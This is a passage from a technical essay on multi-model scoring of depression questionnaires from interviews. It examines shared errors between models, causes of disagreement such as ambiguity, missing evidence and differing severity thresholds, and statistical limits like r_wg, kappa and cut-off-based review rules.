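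The number of such cases is only a minimum for the number of shared errors. Suppose two models both accept the false statement in ten of 100 pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true statement. The check finds those six errors but misses the other four, because accepting the false statement and rejecting the true one looks the same as a correct answer. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair of models jointly accepted was false, and the check could confirm only 2% to 11%.

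### Shared errors in depression ratings

In Lin's depression results, two raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 disagreed on 18% of participants on average when each selected the same number of people. These raters differed from the PHQ-8 on 24%. Raters could only select a participant or not, so two that both differed from the PHQ-8 on a participant must have agreed with each other. An average pair therefore made the same error on an estimated 15% of participants: (24 + 24 − 18) / 2.

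The pair agreed on 82% of participants, and 18% of those shared decisions were wrong according to the PHQ-8. A single rater was wrong on 24% of decisions, so agreement reduced the error rate only modestly. Two raters who each made independent errors on 10% of participants would also have agreed 82% of the time, but both would have been wrong on only 1% of participants.

Some of the 15% may be errors in the questionnaire instead. If a participant understated their symptoms on the form but described them in the interview, raters that correctly detected them would appear to share an error. But Lin also found patterns that could produce real shared errors. Among people below the cut-off, those with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder received more positive screens than their PHQ-8 totals predicted. People who talked more also received more positive screens. Raters may be responding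 to general distress or to the amount of material, but these correlations do not establish the cause.

### A consensus that was 14 points too high

In 2026 the Georgia Tech team made agreement part of its scoring system. That year's eRisk competition had 20 simulated people, and the organisers again withheld the true BDI-II totals until the end. Gong and Guecha describe a system in which one model interviewed a simulated person while another, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, scored the 21 symptoms after every turn. The team repeated each interview many times and submitted the results closest to the consensus.

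The system had two main configurations. In the first, GPT-5-nano also conducted the interviews, and the team chose results close to the median total. In the second, Google's open Gemma 27B model conducted 20 interviews with each persona, and the team gave more weight to interviews that agreed with the others. The agreement between interviews a and b on one symptom was:

A = 1 − |score in a − score in b| / 3

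Identical scores had an agreement of 1, and scores of 0 and 3 had an agreement of 0. An interview's weight was its average agreement with every other interview across all 21 symptoms. The system calculated a weighted median score for each symptom, and the team submitted the interviews whose totals were closest to the sum of those medians.

This rule favours whatever most interviews have in common, correct or not. Suppose a symptom's true score is 0, but 15 of the 20 interviews result in a score of 2 and the other five result in a 0. On that symptom, the average agreement is 0.82 for each interview with the incorrect score of 2 and 0.47 for each with the correct score of 0.

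The system did well overall. Its best run, which used the second configuration, had a closeness of 0.906, or an average error of about 5.9 points, and the team finished second of 21. But for one persona with a true total of 6, the first configuration gave 28 and the second configuration's two submissions averaged 20, which was still 14 points too high. Both totals are in the moderate band, while 6 is in the minimal band, so the two configurations agreed on the wrong severity.

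Both configurations also overestimated the totals of four other personas. For the persona with a true total of 6, the configurations' averages across all interviews were 5.7 points apart, the second-largest gap among the 14 personas the team compared. Flagging gaps above 5 points would have caught that error but missed the other four, where the gaps were between 1.4 and 4.1 points.

Gong and Guecha attribute these errors to personas that deflected questions, because both configurations were wrong in the same direction. Deflection alone does not explain the errors convincingly, since a persona that reveals too little should usually score too low. GPT-5-nano may have inferred too much from what the personas said. It scored the interviews in both configurations, and only the interviewer changed, so agreement between the configurations could not test the scoring. GPT-5-nano did not overrate every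 persona, though, since three others averaged 12 points or less in both configurations.

The personas may also have been at fault, because they ran on a small language model and were not always consistent. One persona denied being hard on itself in one interview and said in another that it was "definitely harder on myself". If a persona described more symptoms than its official total implied, any scorer could have overestimated that total.

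Models can also share errors because they receive the same summary or evidence. In *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tested 34 models on 169 radiology questions, first without help and then with an evidence report that was identical for every model. The median share of models choosing the most popular answer rose from 85% to 97%. Agreement increased around a correct answer on 95 questions and around a wrong one on 11.

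So most of the extra agreement in that study was justified. A screening service runs a risk, however, when one model summarises a conversation and several others score the summary. If the summary leaves out a remark about suicide, all the scoring models could agree on a 0 for that item.

### When agreement and surprise are informative

Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they share errors, but it can still identify answers that are more likely to be correct. When all nine of Kohli's models gave the same answer, it was correct 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the majority answer when at least one model disagreed. If the models' errors had been independent, unanimous answers would have been wrong only about 0.02% of the time instead of 9.1%, so a developer who assumes independence will greatly underestimate the remaining errors.

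A second model is particularly useful when the first gives the same wrong answer on every run. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) tested this with five open models of similar size in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. When a model's own answers were most consistent, the other models disagreed more with its wrong answers than with its right ones. The difference was smaller when its answers varied.

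The second model does not even have to produce its own answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, propose a measure called cross-model perplexity, which is how improbable the first model's answer is according to the second model. If the answer has T tokens (words or parts of words), and the second model gives token t a probability of pₜ, then:

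Cross-model perplexity = exp[ −(1/T) Σ log pₜ ]

When an item score is a single token, its perplexity under the second model is 1 divided by the probability that model assigns to it. If the first model scores someone's sleep problems 0 and the second assigns that score a probability of 0.8, the perplexity is 1.25. If the second model assigns it a probability of only 0.05, the perplexity is 20, and the score is worth checking even if the first model gave it a probability close to 1.

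On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, cross-model perplexity identified wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. In one pair of models, cross-model perplexity was about nine times higher when only the first model was wrong than in the other cases, while the first model's uncertainty hardly changed.

The method fails when both models are missing the same facts. When Qwen checked Mistral's answers to trivia questions, the AUC was 0.42, slightly worse than guessing, while Mistral's own uncertainty gave 0.85. Gorbett and Jana tested only small open models. They found that a second model of similar ability could be enough for multiple-choice questions if it came from a different family, but a stronger one helped with open-ended trivia.

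Agreement makes a score more likely to be correct as long as the models' errors overlap only partly, but surprise exposes a confident error only if the second model does not share it. Hamidieh and colleagues also found that disagreement between models was most informative for tasks with a single correct answer, such as factual questions and translation. Depression items often lack one, since one careful clinician could reasonably give a description of poor sleep a 1 and another could give it a 2. A second model's surprise at a score of 1 may then reflect a different reading of the scale, so it is weaker evidence of an error than it would be for a factual question.

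## What disagreement between models reveals

Models can disagree about an item even when none of them has made a mistake, because a transcript doesn't always determine the correct score. Disagreement can come from the conversation or the questionnaire as well as from a model's error. These problems need different remedies, but the spread between the scores can look the same in every case.

### Four causes of disagreement on one item

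Suppose four models score a person's sleep problems on the PHQ-9. Two give 0 ("not at all") and two give 1 ("several days"), so the standard deviation is 0.5. Any of these transcripts could produce those scores:

| Cause | What the person says | What would settle the score |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words | "My sleep's the same as ever" | Asking what they mean |
| A symptom nobody discussed | They mention being tired, but not how they sleep | Asking about sleep |
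| Different boundaries between scores | "I slept badly on two nights" | A written rule for two bad nights in two weeks |
| Misreading | "My mother can't sleep at all" | Correcting the models that gave a 1 |

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EVIDIAL*, use the remark about the mother as an example of evidence that concerns the wrong person.

A follow-up question would help with the first two transcripts but not with the two bad nights, because the person has already given an exact answer and no option on the scale clearly fits it. A developer can write one rule for that case and apply it to every patient. The remark about the mother is already clear, so the model only has to interpret it correctly.

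Averaging the four scores gives 0.5 in each case. That is a fair summary of two bad nights, but for the mother's insomnia the average still contains half of an error, and no evidence supports any score for the undiscussed symptom.

The same problem occurs with general-knowledge questions. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) tested whether signs of uncertainty, such as variation between a model's answers, could predict its errors. More uncertainty meant more errors on clear questions, but the error rate on ambiguous questions was similar whether uncertainty was high or low. The paper also cites a proof that measures based on several models are guaranteed to track what the models don't know only when the question is unambiguous.

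### Texts that also divide people

Models do tend to disagree more on ambiguous texts. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) used yes-or-no classification tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text concerned gun control. The three researchers separately classified 100 texts from each study, and 13 models classified the same texts with the same instructions. For each text, the researchers used the same formula as Lin to estimate the chance that two randomly chosen models disagree.

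| Average disagreement between models | All three people agreed | The people disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Seven studies with more human agreement | 7.5% | 25.0% |
| Seven studies with less human agreement | 8.5% | 23.9% |

The models were about three times as likely to disagree about a text that had divided the human coders. Despite this strong relationship, disagreement between models is not a reliable test for ambiguity. In the studies with more human agreement, the coders' agreement rates imply that they were unanimous on about 81% of texts. These texts were so common that they account for roughly half of the disagreement between models in those studies.

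Some of that disagreement probably came from weaker models, since the 13 included small ones from 2024. Nakamura and colleagues advise leaving out any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other, because its disagreements may reflect limited ability.

Models can also struggle with medical records where trained people do not. Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, used two Claude models to answer 4,214 questions about the records of 25 heart patients. Two specialists in extracting data from records agreed on about 98% of answers. The models were right about 90% of the time overall, but only 62% of the time on the timing of events and 12% on the reason for a visit to the catheterisation laboratory. Matheson and colleagues argue that if the records had been truly ambiguous, the specialists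 should have disagreed nearly as often. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because the 98% includes many easy questions and the researchers did not record agreement on the hard ones separately.

The scores can also fail to reflect ambiguity. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) removed key details from 539 clear questions so that nobody could answer them without clarification. Measures of the models' uncertainty tended to be too low on these questions. If several models choose the same reading of an ambiguous remark, the spread between them is zero. Asking models directly whether a remark is ambiguous may work better. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but almost always answer it when they aren't asked.

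### Ratings of 101 cancer patients

*Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) investigated the causes of disagreement in real clinical interviews. The study compared each model with a clinician, not with other models, so its figures do not show how often each cause makes models disagree with each other.

Three psychiatrists interviewed 101 adults receiving cancer care at three South Korean hospitals. During each interview, they rated 39 items from 0 to 3, covering psychiatric symptoms, physical symptoms and how much these interfered with the patient's life. Eight ratings were excluded because of faulty recordings, leaving 3,931. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the same items from the Korean transcripts, using one prompt, and gave a short reason for each score.

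The models' ratings agreed closely with the psychiatrists', with an absolute-agreement ICC of 0.87 for GPT-4o, 0.84 for Claude and 0.82 for Gemini. When another psychiatrist rated 30 of the interviews, the ICC with the original ratings was 0.91.

Kim and colleagues then treated a score of 2 or 3 as clinically significant and looked for mismatches, where either the model or the clinician, but not both, gave such a score. They found 904 across the three models. A psychiatrist who did not know which model had produced each rating reviewed them all and decided whether the transcript was ambiguous or the model was definitely wrong.

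| Reason for the mismatch | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous transcript | 97 (39%) | 88 (29%) | 118 (33%) |
| Misapplied severity criteria | 76 (31%) | 89 (30%) | 94 (26%) |
| Misjudged indirect cues | 32 (13%) | 69 (23%) | 88 (25%) |
| Other definite errors | 43 (17%) | 55 (18%) | 55 (15%) |
| Total | 248 | 301 | 355 |

The most common definite error was misapplying the severity criteria by misjudging how often a symptom occurred, how long it lasted or how much it affected the patient. When Claude and Gemini made this error, they usually scored too high (76 of 89 cases and 81 of 94, respectively), whereas GPT-4o scored too low slightly more often than too high. Other errors included using evidence about a different symptom, counting symptoms from outside the previous two weeks, and mistaking the physical effects of cancer or its treatment for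 psychological distress.

The ambiguous cases also show how comparing models with each other could miss a problem. The 303 ambiguous mismatches involved only 170 combinations of patient and item, so on at least 67 of those, two or more models were on the opposite side of the line from the clinician. A developer looking only at the models would have seen most of them, or even all, agree on an item that the transcript could not settle.

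The split between ambiguity and error depends on the reviewer's judgement, although a second reviewer mostly agreed in a sample of 150 mismatches (kappa 0.82). The clinicians had seen and heard the patients, so some apparent errors may reflect a facial expression or tone of voice missing from the transcript. Because the psychiatrists rated all 39 items during the interview, the transcripts probably left fewer symptoms undiscussed than an ordinary conversation would.

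### Different boundaries for different symptoms

A model that scores one symptom too high may score another correctly. *ADAPTS* (Vail, Cicconet and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 204 interviews, using the Hamilton scales for depression and anxiety. A separate prompt for each symptom told the model to find the relevant passages and explain its reasoning before giving a score.

All five models tended to overrate insomnia and anxiety on the depression scale, but the best ones had almost no bias on guilt. Vail and colleagues concluded that the models detected distress but applied different severity thresholds from the clinicians. The insomnia results fit this explanation, since Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini ranked people much as the clinicians did, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.77 on the three insomnia items, but scored their insomnia too high.

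The anxiety results do not fit so well. For psychological anxiety on the depression scale, the correlations were only 0.20 to 0.37, so the models did not even rank people in a similar order. Yet on the same interviews, four of the five models had correlations of 0.66 to 0.76 for anxious mood on the anxiety scale. The transcripts evidently contained enough information about anxiety, so the disagreement more likely came from the depression scale's scoring instructions or the way the clinicians applied them.

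Biases that differ between items are hard to correct by adjusting the total score, because an adjustment that suits the insomnia item would make the guilt item less accurate. The spread of the models' scores may not reveal these biases either, since all five models were biased in the same direction on insomnia.

Vail and colleagues made the scoring rules clearer by adding conventions from experts' notes to the depression prompts, such as ignoring insomnia with a clear external cause. This helped the models rank people but did not always bring their scores closer to the clinicians'. The correlation with the clinicians' totals rose for all five models, most of all for DeepSeek (from 0.80 to 0.88). The average error fell from 4.4 to 3.4 points for Llama and from 3.2 to 2.7 for GPT OSS, but rose by 0.3 to 0.5 points for the other three.

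Nakamura and colleagues had clearer success when they rewrote the instructions for one task, adding better definitions and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement between the human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Several newer models reached agreement of 0.54 to 0.64 with the human coders. Two of the smallest models did worse with the new instructions, perhaps because the instructions were more complicated.

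### Scores without evidence

Models often score a symptom even when the transcript contains little evidence about it. Xu and colleagues examined 2,744 combinations of person and symptom from interviews with 343 people. They judged that the transcript contained enough evidence to rate the symptom in only 17% of cases, some but not enough in 40%, and none in 43%.

Evidence was sufficient in 74% of cases from Chinese psychiatric interviews, but in only 1.9% of cases from a set of English research interviews. The English set came from a collection of 275 interviews, probably the one Lin used, since Lin also used 275. If so, Lin's raters were often scoring symptoms that participants had barely discussed, which would help explain why they disagreed so much.

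However, the 1.9% may be too low. The definition of sufficient evidence was strict, especially for absent symptoms, where the person had to rule out every part of the symptom. Another model also reformatted the English transcripts and may have lost details. Language models made the judgements, but their judgements matched those of human annotators in 76.5% of a sample of 120 cases.

A model can be right without evidence. Xu and colleagues asked three inexpensive models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba whether a symptom was present in 87 cases. Each gave 52 answers that matched the official score, and all three were right on the same 42. The transcript properly supported the answer in only eight of those 42, and in another six it suggested the opposite answer. Telling the models to quote their evidence first did not reduce the number of unsupported correct answers.

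These answers could be correct because the models learned what is typical. If most people in a sample have no sleep problems, a model that assumes so will usually be right. Several models making that assumption would agree and score well in testing, but they could be wrong more often at a clinic where sleep problems are common.

A model might also fill the gap from its general impression of the person. Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a related effect in *Reading Too Much Into It?*, although their models explained social situations and did not score questionnaires. The researchers wrote 604 stories about ambiguous encounters and asked eight models for possible explanations. When the narrator of an identical encounter also disclosed symptoms taken from the PHQ-9, the share of negative explanations rose from 30.5% to 38.9%.

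All eight models became more negative, by 3.5 to 16.5 percentage points. If the same thing happens in screening, models would give a vague remark about sleep a higher score when the person had mentioned feeling low. Models that react strongly to low mood would then disagree with those that react weakly, even though none had more evidence about sleep.

Repeating a question to a model can't replace asking the person being screened. When Fong and colleagues repeated their questions, the models' confidence in their explanations increased even though they had received no new information.

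### When 0 means both "absent" and "unknown"

A rule that scores undiscussed symptoms as 0, like the one in the Georgia Tech prompt, can hide disagreement. One model might treat a symptom as absent and another as unknown, but both would score it 0. Nakamura and colleagues similarly warn that coding every unclear text as zero can increase agreement while making the results less valid.

The total score loses information too. Suppose a conversation covers five of the eight PHQ-8 symptoms, and their scores add up to 8. If the other three are counted as zeros, the person screens negative. But each missing item could add up to 3 points, so the true total could be anywhere from 8 to 17, and the screening result is unknown. For someone whose five scores add up to 0, the total cannot exceed 9, so the result is negative whatever the missing answers are. A service that records missing items can distinguish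 these two people and identify which questions the first still needs to answer.

It is easy to write a prompt that distinguishes an absent symptom from one the post does not mention. Under a prompt in *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a model must mark each PHQ-9 symptom in a social media post as present, absent or unclear, and quote the evidence. It may not choose "absent" merely because the post does not mention the symptom.

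Raters may still differ in how they use a "not assessable" option, which Lenz and colleagues gave to both clinicians and models. Three senior psychiatrists agreed on the correct rating for each of the 100 symptoms in each of the three filmed interviews. The table shows where GPT-5.1's ratings and the clinicians' most common ratings differed from the psychiatrists' ratings.

| Type of error | Clinicians | GPT-5.1 |
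|---|---|---|
| Rated a "not assessable" symptom as present or absent | 44 | 33 |
| Rated an absent symptom as "not assessable" | 3 | 28 |
| Rated a present symptom as "not assessable" | 2 | 9 |
| Rated an absent symptom as present | 14 | 9 |
| Rated a present symptom as absent | 6 | 5 |
| Total | 69 | 84 |

Most of the clinicians' errors came from giving a definite answer when the interview did not support one. Lenz and colleagues describe GPT-5.1 as more conservative than the clinicians. It did choose "not assessable" far more often when the symptom was absent, but it also gave 33 definite answers where the experts thought none was possible.

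Some of the difference is reasonable, because the clinicians watched videos and the models had only transcripts. Nine of the symptoms, including restless movement and reduced emotional expression, depend on observation. GPT-5.1 rated these "not assessable" 63% of the time, compared with 4% for individual clinicians. A clearer scoring rule would not resolve this, because the model lacks the information. Vail and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out three items that depend on observation. But the AMDP study, named after the German system of symptom definitions it used, also found a smaller gap on the other 91 symptoms. GPT-5.1 rated 19% of them "not assessable", while that was the clinicians' most common rating for 11%.

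### Using a model to settle disagreements between clinicians

Since the model and the clinicians made different kinds of errors, Lenz and colleagues tested whether the model could help the clinicians. They formed 2,091 pairs of clinicians who had watched the same interview and simulated three ways of settling their disagreements: picking one of the two ratings at random, using the rating of a board-certified clinician, or using GPT-5.1's rating. The table shows how often each method gave the correct rating on the disputed symptoms.

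| Interview | Random choice | Board-certified clinician | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 42% | 63% | 69% |
| Mania | 46% | 68% | 71% |
| Schizophrenia | 41% | 59% | 52% |

GPT-5.1 beat random choice in all three interviews and beat the board-certified clinicians in two. But it was less accurate on the disputed symptoms than on all symptoms combined. Across all symptoms, it was right 81% of the time for depression, 76% for mania and 60% for schizophrenia. The symptoms the clinicians disagreed on were therefore also harder for the model, which fits what Nakamura and colleagues found with political texts.

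The result is promising but probably too favourable to the model. The researchers picked GPT-5.1 because it had done best on these same three interviews, and only three to nine board-certified clinicians had rated each interview. No clinician saw the model's rating or discussed a case with a colleague. In practice, two clinicians who disagree could also go back to the patient, which would help more than a third opinion if the interview had left something out.

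### Telling the causes apart

A developer can learn more from disagreement by giving the models a separate answer for "not discussed", so that missing evidence no longer looks like a difference in severity. If the models also quote the text they based each score on, a reader can see when one has, for example, attributed a mother's insomnia to the patient.

However, differences between quotations are weak evidence on their own, because Loweimi and colleagues found that models often listed different words even when their scores were similar. Explanations may also help identify errors. In the Korean study, errors tended to be larger when a model's explanation went further beyond what the patient had said, although difficult cases could have caused both.

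Differences in where models draw the line between scores are easier to see across many patients. If one model nearly always scores sleep a point higher than another, they probably use different boundaries. If the model with the higher score varies from patient to patient, ambiguity or misreading is more likely. This comparison needs no labels, but it cannot show which model's boundary is right.

When models disagree, rewriting the scoring rule and running them again can help show whether the rule or the person's answer was unclear. If the rule didn't say how to score two bad nights, a clearer rule can fix that. The models may still disagree about an answer like "the same as ever", because no scoring rule can establish what the person meant.

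Even experts will disagree about some cases. In *DepressLLM* (2025), two psychiatrists reviewed a model's assessment of one person's account. One thought the model had mistaken past symptoms for current ones, while the other thought its judgement was appropriate because the person had often mentioned panic and depression.

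## Choosing a limit for acceptable disagreement

Models will disagree about some patients however carefully a developer writes the instructions, so a service has to decide how much disagreement to accept before a person checks the result. It can set a fixed limit, borrow a convention from research on human raters, measure how much trained clinicians disagree, check whether the disagreement changes the screening result, or fit a limit to its own labelled cases. Only the last two methods take account of what happens to the patient, and only fitting a limit to labelled cases can show how many people the software would miss.

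### One line for every item

Miyaguchi and colleagues set their limit at a standard deviation of 0.5 without deriving it. Using a fixed limit means assuming that the same spread matters equally on every item and for every patient. Such a limit is easy to apply and needs no labels, but because it is set without labels, it is not tied to how often the accepted scores are wrong.

When four models give a single patient whole-number scores that all lie within one point of each other, the standard deviation is 0, 0.43 or 0.50. The next possible value is 0.71, so any limit from 0.50 to 0.70 accepts the same sets of scores and amounts to a rule that no two models may differ by more than one point. The exact limit matters more when the item scores are probability-weighted averages, because the standard deviation can then take almost any value.

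### Conventions from human ratings

Psychologists who study workplaces have long needed to know whether several judges agree about one thing, such as a job candidate. James, Demaree and Wolf (1983), in *Estimating Within-Group Interrater Reliability With and Without Response Bias*, set out an index called r_wg, which compares the judges' variance with the variance expected from random scoring:

r_wg = 1 − s² / σ², where σ² = (A² − 1) / 12

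Here s² is the variance of the judges' scores and A is the number of answer options. The formula for σ² assumes that random judges choose every option equally often. An r_wg of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means as much spread as random scoring would produce.

An item scored 0 to 3 has four options, so σ² is 15/12, or 1.25. A standard deviation of 0.5 is a variance of 0.25, which gives an r_wg of 1 − 0.25/1.25, or 0.80. Researchers usually require an r_wg of at least 0.70, which on this item allows a variance of up to 0.375, or a standard deviation of about 0.61.

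The 0.70 rule has a weak basis. O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, traces it to what was essentially a phone call in 1987, and doubts that James and colleagues meant researchers to adopt it so widely. Some researchers have justified it by analogy with reliability, for which 0.70 is a common minimum. But reliability and agreement are separate properties. O'Neill also lists a set of finer bands, which correspond to these spreads on a four-option item:

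| r_wg | Usual description | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91–1.00 | Very strong agreement | Below about 0.35 |
| 0.71–0.90 | Strong | About 0.35–0.61 |
| 0.51–0.70 | Moderate | About 0.61–0.79 |
| 0.31–0.50 | Weak | About 0.79–0.94 |
| 0–0.30 | Lack of agreement | About 0.94–1.12 |

Another convention uses the average deviation, which is the average distance between the scores and their mean. A common rule limits it to one-sixth of the number of options, or 0.67 on a four-option item. As O'Neill explains, this rule also assumes uniform random scoring and a minimum reliability of 0.70, so it does not provide independent support for the r_wg convention. The two rules can still give different answers:

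| Four models' scores | SD | r_wg | Average deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 2 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.38 |
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0, 1, 1, 2 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0, 0, 1, 2 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| 0, 0, 3, 3 | 1.50 | −0.80 | 1.50 |

*These r_wg values use the population variance. Researchers usually use the sample variance, which gives lower values, such as 0.73 for 1, 1, 2, 2.*

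The scores 0, 1, 1 and 2 pass the average-deviation rule but fail the r_wg rule, because squaring the distances gives more weight to the two outlying scores. In the last row, r_wg is negative because the models disagree more than random scorers would. Researchers often replace negative values with 0. In *Statistical properties of the rWG(J) index of agreement*, Cohen, Doveh and Eick (2001) found in simulations that this replacement makes agreement look better than it is, although the effect is negligible when agreement is strong. A screening service should keep the negative values, because they identify the patients who split the models into opposing groups.

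The version of r_wg for a whole questionnaire can be seriously misleading. If v is the average item variance divided by σ², and J is the number of items, then:

r_wg(J) = J(1 − v) / [J(1 − v) + v]

When two models score every BDI-II item 1 and two others score every item 2, the two pairs' totals differ by 21 points. Yet v is 0.2, so r_wg(J) is 16.8/17, or 0.99. O'Neill warns that long questionnaires will almost always appear to have very high agreement on this index.

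Kappa and the ICC also have conventional bands. On the widely used scale of Landis and Koch (1977), a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. By a common guide, an ICC of 0.75 or more is good. Both statistics depend on the people being rated as well as the raters, so the same value can mean different things in different groups, and the bands don't account for this. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) examines the paradoxes this dependence causes for kappa.

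In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten doctors judged whether several language models had answered medical questions correctly. Pairs of doctors agreed on 89% of one model's answers and 83% of another's, but kappa was lower for the first model (0.62) than for the second (0.66), because only about 14% of the first model's answers were correct.

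The single-item r_wg is the most practical of these conventions because it applies to one patient at a time, unlike kappa and the ICC. But it does not test whether the item measures what it should, because James and colleagues assume that earlier research has established this.

### Different limits for different items

The r_wg calculation also shows why one limit does not suit every item. Its standard form compares the models with random scorers who use all four options equally (a uniform distribution). But raters who all tend to choose the same end of the scale will give similar scores even when they know nothing about the patient. James and colleagues therefore suggest replacing the uniform distribution with one that reflects the shared tendency. In one of their examples, r_wg for the same ten ratings was 0.86 with the uniform distribution and 0.36 with a strongly skewed one.

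Language models tend to give low scores when their prompt tells them to score undiscussed symptoms as 0. If, without any real information, they would score an item 0 in 85% of cases, 1 in 10%, 2 in 4% and 3 in 1%, the expected variance would be 0.31 instead of 1.25. For the scores 0, 0, 0 and 1, r_wg would then be 0.39 instead of 0.85. The 0.70 rule would allow a standard deviation of only 0.30, which four models giving whole-number scores could meet only if they all gave the same score.

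James and colleagues advise against choosing the comparison distribution just by looking at the scores, because a cluster of low scores may be genuine. One of their alternatives is to have the judges fill in response scales with no questions attached. A developer could similarly have the models score transcripts that never mention the symptom. Because several distributions may be plausible, they also recommend reporting the range of results.

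For the item on suicidal thoughts, a case should go to a clinician if any model gives a score above 0, however small the spread between scores. The usual limits on spread would accept scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1, and every limit would accept 1, 1, 1 and 1, although a person needs to look at both cases.

Referring a patient whenever any model flags suicide risk produces more false alarms as a service adds models. If each of four models wrongly flags 2% of patients, the service will wrongly refer between 2% and 8% of them, depending on how much the errors overlap. That is acceptable for an item where a missed case could be fatal. The rule cannot help if the conversation never covered suicide, so someone still has to ask the patient about it.

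### What three or four models can show

A spread based on three or four models is a very rough estimate of how much suitable models in general would disagree. Suppose a quarter of them would score an item 2 and the rest would score it 0. The standard deviation among all suitable models is 0.87, which is above the limits discussed so far. But four models chosen at random would all give the same score, and so have a spread of zero, 32% of the time, and three would do so 44% of the time.

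The estimate is just as imprecise for total scores. If four models' totals have a standard deviation of 2 points by the sample formula, the 95% confidence interval for models in general runs from 1.1 to 7.5 points. With three models, it runs from 1.0 to 12.6. (These intervals assume that the totals follow a normal distribution.)

Small groups can also agree by chance. Four programs that chose every score at random would pass the 0.70 rule for r_wg on 18% of items, and three would pass on 34%. Three random programs would give identical scores 6% of the time, so even perfect agreement between three models on a single item is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. O'Neill notes that small groups of human raters rarely reach significance either. Dunlap, Burke and Smith-Crowe (2003) showed in *Accurate tests of statistical significance for r(WG) and average deviation interrater agreement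 indexes* that the most common test was also too strict, and offered a more accurate one based on simulated random ratings.

Scoring hundreds of patients gives a much better estimate of an item's typical spread, but does not make the estimate for any one patient more precise. Treating the models as a fixed panel avoids this imprecision, but the limit then applies only to that panel.

### The spread among trained clinicians

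A service could instead accept as much disagreement between models as there is between trained clinicians who score the same item from the same material. This limit is more meaningful than a conventional one because it reflects how hard the item is, but it assumes that the clinicians' disagreement is acceptable.

A model's agreement with doctors has to be compared with doctors' agreement measured in the same way. Philipp and colleagues compared each doctor with the majority view of the other nine and found an average kappa of 0.71. The best of nine models, Gemini 3 Flash, came close to this human standard, with a kappa of 0.69 against the majority of all ten doctors. When the researchers compared the doctors in pairs, the average kappa was only 0.61. Comparing the model's 0.69 with that figure would have led to the wrong conclusion that the model agreed better than a doctor.

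Clinicians' disagreement can also be too generous a limit. When the same doctors rated how difficult each question was, their agreement was only 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models held to that standard could pass with agreement only slightly better than chance. When clinicians disagree this much about a symptom, the service needs a better question or a clearer scoring rule.

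Clinicians may also decline to give a score. In the German study, the typical doctor declined to judge 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine models declined at most 0.51% of the time overall. If a clinic measured how much its clinicians' scores differ using only the items they scored, it would leave out some of the hardest cases, which the models would still score.

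The German study used exam-style questions, so its figures do not provide a limit for depression items. A clinic would probably have to measure its own limit, for example by having three clinicians independently score 30 of its transcripts and calculating the spread of their scores. It should then compare this with the spread among three models, since the number of raters affects the result. Even models that match the clinicians' spread could all be wrong in the same direction.

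### Disagreement that changes the decision

The limits so far concern how far apart the scores are. For a screening service, it often matters more whether they lead to different decisions. With a cut-off of 10, a small spread can split the decision while a large one leaves it unanimous:

| Four models' totals | SD | Screening result |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 9, 11, 12 | 1.6 points | Two negative, two positive |
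| 15, 18, 21, 24 | 3.4 points | All positive |

A limit of 2 points would accept the scores for the first patient and send the second to a reviewer, even though the first is the only patient for whom the models disagree about the need for further assessment. A rule that requires the models to agree on that decision would send only the first patient to a reviewer. This rule depends only on the cut-off, so it would not suit a service that also uses the total score to decide how urgently to see someone. For example, it would accept the second patient's scores, although they range from moderately severe to severe depression.

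The rule also accepts fragile decisions. Totals of 10, 10, 10 and 11 all give a positive result, but scoring one item a point lower would change three of the four results. If all the models tend to score two points too high, they will agree on a positive result for someone whose correct total is 8. A service can add a margin, for example by reviewing anyone whose average total is within two points of the cut-off.

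Models may reach the same total for different reasons. On the PHQ-8, one model could score the first three symptoms 3 and the rest 0, while another scores the next three symptoms 3 and the rest 0. Both totals are 9, which is below the cut-off, so the result is negative. To catch such cases, a developer can add up the lowest score that any model gave each item, then do the same with the highest. If both sums fall on the same side of the cut-off, no combination of the models' item scores could change the result. Here the sums are 0 and 18, which fall on opposite sides, so a person should check the case.

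The number of models also matters, because adding more makes it more likely that at least one will disagree. Lin calculated that two raters with an AUC of at least 0.70 would disagree on an average of 40% of participants, while ten would split on 94%. A service that required ten such raters to be unanimous would send nearly everyone to a reviewer.

### Recalibration with 40 labelled people

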